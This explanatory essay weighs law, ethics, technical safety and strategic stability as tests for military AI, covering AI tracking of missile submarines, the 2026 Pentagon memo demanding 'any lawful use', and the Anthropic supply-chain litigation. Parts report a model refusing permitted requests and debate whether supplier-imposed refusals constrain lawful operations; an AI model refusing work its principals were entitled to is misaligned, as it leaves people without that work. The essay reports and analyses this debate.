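# Strategic stability and safety as tests for military AI, alongside law and ethics

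## What it means for military AI to be lawful, ethical, safe or stabilising

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, both in weapons and in software that helps people watch, plan and decide. Most of the rules and principles that governments have written for it require its use to be lawful and ethical. Some scholars, research institutes and governments want to add two more standards, technical safety and strategic stability. A system is technically safe when it does what its operators intend, within known limits, and causes no serious harm when it fails. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to build arms against each other. Each of the four standards is a test that a military AI system, use or policy must pass to be acceptable.

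Armed forces now use AI at most steps between detecting a possible target and attacking it. The American Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, software that analyses information and proposes options or targets to a human who decides. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that it began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone footage. It now combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, and offers commanders ways to strike. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of its users. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Maven helped their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

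Autonomous weapons select targets themselves. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to New York Times reporting relayed in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had sent the drone towards the station, but its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose what to hit on the last stretch. For surveillance, the Royal Navy (2025) announced Atlantic Bastion, a network of ships, submarines, aircraft and uncrewed vessels that share AI-powered acoustic detection, with the first equipment due in the water in 2026. For cyber operations, War on the Rocks (2026) cites a threat report by the AI company Anthropic, which describes a range of actors using widely available models in attacks below the threshold of war. For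 early warning of nuclear attack, a Cold War precedent is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) treats it as a cautionary case.

### The legal and ethical tests

For military AI to be lawful, its use must comply with the law that binds the state, chiefly the UN Charter and international humanitarian law (IHL). The Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. IHL governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war.

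Three rules of IHL come up constantly in debates about AI. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians, verify targets, and avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) stresses that these duties stay with states and commanders however autonomous the system is.

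Before fielding a new weapon, means or method of warfare, states must also review whether international law would prohibit its use. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States, never joined the protocol, but Assaad and Dorsey say the duty arguably binds them too, as customary law. AI complicates these reviews because a learning model can change afterwards and users can turn an approved system to a new purpose. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, a video-analysis tool that became a targeting tool as its operators experimented with it.

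The legal test applies mainly to a weapon or to a particular use of one, and a state can pass on the weapon but fail on the use. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle satisfy an Article 36 review. They worry about how an army uses the output when so much of it arrives so quickly. According to War on the Rocks, officers reported spending 20 seconds on a target that the software had identified. Israel denies the allegation that it knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths, partly through Lavender, and inspecting the software alone could not settle that dispute.

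Ethics goes further than law, since a lawful act can still be wrong. The ethical test covers both how a system is used and the conduct of the people behind it, including whether they exercise real judgement, whether anyone answers for mistakes, and whether they should keep some decisions from a machine even where no rule requires it. The disputes over Maven have been about ethics in this sense. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against their company's part in the project, and Google let the contract lapse. Anthropic, whose Claude model later let users query Maven in ordinary language, demanded that the Pentagon not use the model for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. Newsmax reports that the arrangement broke down over this demand. Neither objection rested on a claim that the work was illegal, so the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy for the AI it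 buys leaves no room for such limits.

### The safety and stability tests

A finding that a system is technically safe holds only for conditions like those in which it has been tested. A model that identifies vehicles well over open farmland, for example, may do badly in a crowded city. Engineers assess safety through testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the work of showing that a system performs as required. Assaad and Dorsey want TEVV to cover a system's whole life, including software updates after deployment. They acknowledge that it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully replicate one.

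The Zaporizhzhia strike helps to keep safety and law apart. The drone failed to steer around a building and blew up before it reached its target, which is a failure of safety. Had it flown perfectly, it would have hit a petrol station, and the lawfulness of that attack would have depended on the station's military role and on who was standing nearby. Better software would have answered neither point. (The headline of Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is a little strong for the same reason: people had chosen the station.)

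An engineering failure in military AI can also create a problem between rivals. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an adversary may misread an erroneous output as a deliberate act. This is one route to inadvertent escalation, in which acts intensify a conflict though nobody meant them to.

Strategic stability is a relation between states, so applying the test requires looking at geography, both sides' forces, and what each government believes about the other. Definitions differ. The easiest to work with is the narrow one in *Out of the Loop Again*, which defines stability as the lack of incentives for any country to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike.

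Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to strike first during a crisis. It is weak when each government believes that whoever fires first will fare much better, because then even a government that wants peace has a reason to fire first. Arms-race stability concerns the slower-acting incentive to build up forces or rush out new ones. It is weak when one side's purchases convince the other that it must buy more too. The same action can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken the other. For example, a state that doubles its number of well-hidden missiles may reduce the incentive to strike first in the next crisis, since nobody could hope to destroy them all, while provoking its rival to build more weapons.

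### Tracking a rival's missile submarines

Ballistic missile submarines carry nuclear missiles and stay hidden at sea while on patrol. They are the most important part of several nuclear powers' second-strike forces, the nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a strike that completely disarmed an opponent is nearly impossible today, partly because the attacker does not know where all the opposing launchers and submarines are. If one state learned to find the submarines, such a strike would become easier.

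China is attempting something similar. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) describes the five layers of its "Transparent Ocean" project. These are seabed observatories and passive listening arrays; relay buoys; ships and aircraft; ocean-watching satellites; and an AI layer that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Each sensor picks up only a faint, ambiguous trace of a submarine, such as a sound or a small magnetic ripple. The AI layer would combine these traces in real time into a running estimate of the submarine's location. The project is still in research and prototyping, and Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because communicating under water is so hard. This example assumes that the project succeeds.

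The legal test gives little trouble. Listening from international waters is not a use of force under the Charter. Nor is it an attack, so the rules on distinction and proportionality do not yet come into play. If the owner connects the network to torpedoes, it will need a legal review, but the target in view is a warship, and there is hardly a clearer military objective. (Sensors laid in another state's territorial waters would raise a separate legal problem, which the owner can avoid by putting them elsewhere.)

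The network would also pass most ethical checklists. It doesn't watch civilians or put them at risk, and humans make every decision that follows from what it finds. A consequentialist could object that it makes nuclear war more likely. That is a serious ethical objection, but its factual claims all come from the stability test. For safety, we can assume that long trials have gone well, that operators know in which waters the detections are unreliable, and that a failure blanks the screen without hurting anyone.

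Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its assured retaliation. In a crisis, a government that thinks it may soon lose its submarines has a reason to launch their missiles early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how a government might, short of launching, move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. In calmer times, the government has a reason to build more missiles or more places to hide them. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect persistent tracking to weaken deterrence and spur an arms race. The United Kingdom would be among the most exposed states because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned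 Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* raises the question of how such a state would then approach arms control.

Greater reliability makes the network safer but more destabilising. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that even a low probability of one weapon surviving to retaliate could be enough to deter an attack. An attacker has little reason to rely on a patchy network, so the rival has the most to fear from one that performs very well in its trials.

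The same technology can also have the opposite effect on stability. Stefanick (2025) points out that technologies that could threaten missile submarines can also protect them from the vessels that hunt them. He judges protection the more likely outcome because geography and oceanography make it hard to track a submarine for long. If a state used the same sensors and software around its own submarines' patrol areas, the TEVV results might be just as good, and its second-strike force would be more secure.

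Analysts disagree about how close anyone is to a detection network that could threaten missile submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that it does so incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Chinese articles have claimed that such a network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, respond that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target vessel sounds.

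AI Frontiers is more worried, and expects AI-assisted research to change the situation by the mid-2030s. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. A century of advances would then arrive by 2040, within the service life of submarines that the United States is now building. Sanchez's conclusion deserves more weight for the near term because it rests on an examination of particular technologies.

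But fear that the network might work is enough to make the rival react. The purpose of a real system can also look different to a rival. The Royal Navy presents Atlantic Bastion as a response to Russian submarine activity and says Russia is preparing to target undersea cables and pipelines. In *The Atlantic Bastion*, Kaushal and Black recommend extending the system eastward into the Barents Sea, and also want the navy to regain the ability to operate under the ice to counter Russian missile submarines. A planner in Moscow who reads both documents cannot be sure that the system is meant only to protect cables and not also to counter those submarines.

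People who accept all of this still disagree about which standards a state should answer to. Some think it should answer only to the law. Others would add ethics, as responsible-use frameworks do, and believe that law and ethics together already cover accidents and escalation. They can cite the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a 2024 summit in Seoul, endorsed by more than 60 states, which asks for safeguards against malfunction alongside compliance with law and ethics. They can add that escalation involving nuclear-armed states was a recurring worry in the 2025 consultations that Afina summarises in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* for the UN's disarmament research institute.

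Listing stability and safety as concerns does not make them tests that a system could fail. A legal review can end in a system's rejection, but it is much less clear who would reject one on grounds of stability, or what evidence about a rival's fears they would need. Safety poses a milder version of the same problem, since somebody must decide how much testing is enough. It is also unclear which test should prevail when the results conflict. A navy that could find its enemy's missile submarines but chose not to for the sake of stability would give up a military advantage. War on the Rocks raises a similar concern about safety guardrails, which may constrain the military that adopts them while its adversaries do without.

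## The view that lawfulness is enough

People who would hold military AI to the law alone can still think accidents and escalation matter. Their view is about who outside an armed force may set limits on it. On this view, a legislature may forbid a use of AI, states may ban it by treaty, and courts may enforce either rule. But they think a software company, an ethics board or a panel of arms-control experts should have no power to forbid what the law permits. Commanders and their political superiors would then judge whether a tool is reliable enough to field or would alarm a rival too much.

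Much of the appeal of this view is democratic. Voters can replace the elected governments that write statutes and ratify treaties, but they don't choose the people who write a company's terms of service. If each supplier could veto some lawful operations, the firms that happened to build the best models would control part of a country's defence policy, and later suppliers might have much less appealing scruples than earlier ones.

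Law is also easier to apply than the alternatives. Armed forces have legal advisers, manuals and rules of engagement, and courts have decades of cases on what counts as a military objective. An officer ordered to avoid "destabilising" actions would have to guess what a foreign government fears. The UN Charter and the core rules of IHL also already bind Russia and China, whereas a state that adopts a further test on its own binds only itself. Extra tests could also weaken the law by making it look like one consideration among several.

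The most practical argument is that commanders must know that a tool will perform a lawful task when they need it. Unlike a rifle, a language model can be trained by a company to refuse requests. An air-defence crew that discovers such a refusal during an attack has no time to appeal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business.

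### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, made this view its purchasing policy on 9 January 2026 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

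Taken alone, the clause restricts only suppliers. The department could reject a vendor's limits and still hold itself to strict testing standards. But elsewhere in the memo Hegseth loosened those standards too. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend). He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

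Officials may therefore still insist on technical safety, but the board can set aside any safeguard that Congress has not written into law. Strategic stability gets even less attention. Hegseth described military AI as a race, and the unclassified text contains no instruction to consider how rivals might respond to what the department fields. One of its seven leading projects, Project Grant, is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which could reasonably leave a rival unsure what that pressure will involve.

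### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms ruled out some uses that the law might allow. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of the company's model for national-security customers, under a policy that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for staff to use AI, and asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin sets out this largely undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

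On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and told them that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. They had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a supply-chain risk.

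Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two separate statutes. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes between them in its appeal brief, and the distinction explains much of what happened in court. But the talks had not quite ended. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft contract.

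The company refused the two uses for different reasons, which are easy to conflate, as Lin did in the opening of her March ruling.

The copy in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* begins with the judge's summary of Anthropic's position that Claude is "not ready for safe use" in either role.

That description is fair for weapons. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. This objection concerns technical safety, and it would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. On surveillance, Anthropic mentioned a technical risk, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its larger objection was about rights. The company argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible in ways that existing law "was not written to address", and a better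 model would make that problem worse.

The department answered both objections by saying that it must be free to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Hegseth repeated this when he announced the designation, and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said that Anthropic had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Amodei responded, in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

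On surveillance, this answer doesn't address the objection that the law has fallen behind. For instance, US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without the warrant they would need to demand such records from a phone company. Software that can combine millions of these records into individual profiles raises the question of rights even if every purchase is lawful. On weapons, the answer is incomplete because a model may perform a lawful task unreliably. But the objection to the phone call is a good one, since no commander should have to call a supplier during a missile attack.

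Lin found no evidence for Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. The government's main example of a refusal came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

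### What the courts decided

Lin blocked the first designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war.

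On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Both sides agreed that the department could choose another supplier, and she did not hold that it had to accept Anthropic's terms.

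The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute in this case is broader because, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, it covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the motives are good. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's statement that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

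The government had by then given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates. The two courts disagree more directly about retaliation. The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, as summarized in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), while Lin attributed the measures before her to the company's speech.

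Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one of the two designations is void and the other is in force.

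Neither court had to decide whether lawfulness is the only standard military AI should meet, but the department's case relied on more than law. In his memo, Michael warned of hidden biases and of "drift", a decline in a model's performance. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The department and the company both thought unpredictability mattered, but they disagreed about who should act on it.

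### Does law already cover accidents and escalation?

If existing law already deals with accidents and escalation, separate tests for safety and stability would add little. Four bodies of law are relevant. The duty to take precautions in attack does the most for safety, and it already makes a good part of what people call AI safety a legal requirement. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A commander who knows that a model confuses buses with troop carriers in city traffic cannot lawfully rely on it there when a better method is available.

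But the duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible and what the commander had reason to know, so an honest mistake with a poorly understood system may break no rule. No treaty sets an acceptable error rate. The duty is also meant to protect civilians, so it barely covers serious safety failures that harm only a state's own or allied forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

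National law sometimes fills this gap. In the same war, one British tank fired on another, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court let negligence claims over the incident proceed. The claimants argued that the Ministry of Defence should have supplied better identification equipment. Since the US Supreme Court decided Feres v. United States in 1950, however, American courts have barred service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service.

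Legal review comes before a weapon is used. International humanitarian law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, so reviewers need test results, and a sufficiently erratic autonomous weapon should fail. But reviewers only have to decide whether international law would forbid the weapon's use. A weapon can be accurate enough to pass and still break down often or endanger its crew. Reviewers also don't have to consider how a rival will react. The duty to review covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether that includes decision-support systems, and software that warns of a missile attack probably falls outside it, although a false warning could start a war.

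Rapid deployment makes reviews harder. Anthropic replaces a Claude model by training a new one, so an assessment of the old model may be of little use in judging its successor. Hegseth wants successors in service within 30 days. The United States never joined the protocol, and its requirement for a review rests largely on the department's own directives. It is unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board could waive that requirement as "non-statutory".

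The main legal rule on escalation is the UN Charter's ban on force. A government that strikes first because it fears losing its missile submarines has probably broken the law, because self-defence requires an armed attack or, on a wider reading, an imminent one. A defender of the legal test can therefore argue that escalation to war nearly always involves an unlawful act by someone, and that a stability test would add little if every state obeyed the Charter.

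But a government in a crisis may misread a sensor and sincerely believe that it is acting in self-defence against a coming attack. The Charter gives it no way to discover the mistake in the few minutes available. Crisis stability is about keeping governments out of that position.

The ban on force also barely restricts peacetime deployment. It covers threats, but a capability is not an unlawful threat merely because another state finds it frightening. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. A navy may therefore switch on a network that tracks a rival's missile submarines, and the rival may lawfully put its missiles on higher alert. The most serious gap in the legal test is that both governments can obey the law at every step and still end up closer to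 nuclear war.

State responsibility applies after the event. Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, which largely restate customary law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and owes full reparation for any breach of international law. A government cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming its software. But an accident may not involve a breach. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. India expressed regret and later dismissed three officers. Pakistan called for a joint inquiry, but none took place. Lawyers differ on whether an unintended launch counts as a use of force. Pakistan's restraint did more than any rule of liability to keep the incident from escalating.

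Someone who holds that lawfulness is enough can concede all these gaps and say that political leaders should fill them through policy or new legislation. This is a strong argument against vetoes by suppliers. But policy is a weak remedy when a board can waive it every month. Legislation is stronger, and The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

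Legislators would still need a standard other than current law to decide what to prohibit. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences that had been lawful until then. They explained in the preamble that limits would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The negotiators had to make these judgements about strategic stability before there was any law to apply.

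## The view that law and ethics together are enough

Most governments that have written rules for military AI think law alone is not enough, and they rely mainly on ethics for the rest. They publish responsible-use frameworks, which are non-binding principles for developing and using military AI. They reason that law sets the minimum, ethical principles guide the choices the law leaves open, and good engineering helps people follow both. On this view, separate tests for safety and stability would add little, because a responsible armed force already has to consider accidents and escalation.

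The most developed version of the argument is in *Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international panel of experts that the Dutch government launched in 2023. The commissioners want developers to build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage. One of their worries is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. A commander who approves a list of targets this way may attack a building that nobody has verified, although IHL requires verification. An engineer who designs a display to make doubtful identifications obvious therefore helps the commander obey the law.

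Ethical principles can also cover harms that the law misses. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares seven sets of principles with existing law. A system prone to friendly-fire incidents, like the Patriot shootings of 2003, would break no rule of IHL, but he points out that it would be a problem under the principle of governability, which covers detecting unintended behaviour and being able to switch the system off.

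The commissioners also distinguish responsibility under international law from moral responsibility, which can remain when nobody has broken a rule. Moral responsibility can include a duty to explain what happened or to compensate for the damage. On this account, India could have owed Pakistan an explanation for its accidental missile launch whether or not the launch broke international law.

A supporter can treat escalation similarly. Fielding a system that made nuclear war more likely would be wrong, and officials who took ethics seriously would see that without a separate test or a definition of stability that rival governments could agree on. The approach also has a diplomatic advantage. Around 60 states have endorsed texts of this kind, and many would probably have refused if the drafters had included a maximum failure rate or a duty to give up weapons that frighten a neighbour.

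### Principles for national forces and NATO

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives their wording:

- **Responsible:** personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
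- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The last two principles are largely about technical safety, although the department called all five ethical. Liivoja thinks the word "ethical" in such documents doesn't refer to any coherent ethical theory, and that some of the principles are more prudential than ethical. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that drafted the American principles, gives the need to keep a competitive advantage in AI as one of its reasons for proposing them (*DIB AI Principles supporting document*).

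NATO's members agreed on six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Much of the list follows the American text, but lawfulness is now a separate principle. Liivoja takes this to mean that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which lists five ethical principles in an annex: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The main text covers safety and legal obligations alongside these principles, so British officials did not treat every concern as a matter of ethics.

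JSP 936, a ministry directive of November 2024, shows how broadly human-centricity can apply. It requires staff to identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and to check that the benefits outweigh the harms. In theory, the people affected could include the population of a rival state that would suffer if a crisis escalated. But estimating that effect is a job for a strategist, and a team assessing software is unlikely to have one.

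Singapore's defence ministry had already taken a different approach in 2021, when it made safety one of its four principles. The ministry wants developers to focus on failures in safety-critical settings, and to protect the people and equipment around a system as well as the platform that carries it.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States promoted much of its national approach internationally through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023, which roughly 60 states had endorsed a year later. Endorsing states say they will implement ten measures, including legal reviews, training and oversight by senior officials. Two deal with technical safety. Under one, states should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of their systems, and check that systems that keep learning have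 not lost critical safety features. Under the other, they should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The only reference to stability is a phrase in the preamble, where the endorsers agree that military AI can and should "enhance international security". An earlier version, from February 2023, included a measure on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear use, but the United States dropped it before November.

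The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that same February. GC REAIM reports that 58 states endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit, in The Hague, and 63 endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul. In The Hague, states stressed that military AI should not undermine international security and stability, and warned that adopting it without enough testing might cause harm. In Seoul, they listed arms races, miscalculation and escalation among the risks, and supported further talks on confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival.

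Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed the final text. That was the count on the closing day, and more states joined later. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singaporean school of international studies, put the number at 40 three weeks afterwards. An undated list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. The United States and China are still missing. Both had endorsed the text from The Hague, and the United States alone had endorsed the one from Seoul. (Dawn leaves China out of both earlier texts, which is a mistake for 2023.)

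Of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are on the Spanish list. The list includes Pakistan, South Korea and Ukraine but not their rivals India, North Korea and Russia. Their absence matters little for technical safety, since a state can improve its own testing whatever its neighbours do. But a promise to avoid miscalculation does much less for stability when only one of two rivals has made it.

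The A Coruña text, *Pathways to Action*, is more practical than the earlier summit texts but not more demanding. It invites states, companies and universities to act (REAIM, 2026), whereas endorsers of the Political Declaration say they "will" implement its measures. Under the A Coruña text, states should write TEVV requirements into procurement, tie each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep records that help them learn from incidents, and certify systems "where appropriate". States also acknowledge that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them.

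On stability, the endorsers mention miscalculation and escalation in their first paragraph. Much later, they recommend voluntary confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information on national policies, holding joint exercises and "considering" arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

The Global Commission had asked for more. Its first principle is that military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles, to preserve human life and peace. This treats law and ethics as means to peace. The second principle calls for systematic testing, though mainly to protect human agency and accountability.

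The commission's recommendations are more specific. They include national policies grounded in rigorous testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and a legally binding agreement that the decision to authorise nuclear weapons stays under human control. The commissioners then say that states could pursue this through national policy declarations instead, which is hard to reconcile with "legally binding". RSIS notes that governments at A Coruña left out three of the five recommendations, including the nuclear one.

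### Where the texts mention safety and stability

The table below separates operative commitments, in which the drafters or endorsers say what they will or should do, from mentions in a preamble or a list of risks. The American, British and NATO entries cover the principles themselves, not every related document. None of the international texts is legally binding.

| Text | Technical safety | Strategic stability |
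|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, five principles (2020) | Named; operative (testing, ability to deactivate) | Not named |
| NATO, six principles (2021) | Named; operative (testing, ability to deactivate) | Not named |
| UK, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | Named; operative (reliability, harm mitigation) | Not named |
| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | Mentioned as a concern (premature adoption) | Named in a general statement, with no measures attached |
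| *Political Declaration* (2023) | Named; operative (testing, safeguards against failure) | "International security" in the preamble only |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Named; operative (safeguards against malfunction) | Named among the risks; further talks on confidence-building |
| GC REAIM (2025) | Named; operative (rigorous TEVV) | Peace named as a purpose; operative only on nuclear authorisation |
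| REAIM, *Pathways to Action* (2026) | Named; operative (TEVV), by invitation | Escalation named as a risk; voluntary confidence-building |

This may mean that safety and stability are already part of being "responsible", so nobody needs to add them, or that governments have mentioned both without setting a standard that anyone could fail. The first reading fits safety fairly well but stability poorly.

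Some of the commitments do impose safety requirements. A weapon that nobody can switch off is not governable, and a system must have a defined use to count as reliable under the 2020 principles. The second requirement is stricter than it looks. In its January 2026 memo, the Department of War set out to give three million staff access to leading AI models and to reward experimentation with them, which does not seem to be an "explicit, well-defined" use.

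The 2020 principles require the department to test a system's safety but set no minimum result, so a system could perform poorly in its trials and still comply. At A Coruña, states agreed that requirements should be "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", which lets a government accept more failures from a system it badly wants.

Defenders of the frameworks can answer that no sensible statement of principle contains a failure rate, because a missile interceptor and a program that schedules truck repairs need different limits, which engineers should set case by case. This is right, but somebody must then have the authority to set the limit and to reject a system that misses it. *Pathways to Action* encourages states to appoint a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent, but it describes the job as coordination and does not mention a power to stop a project.

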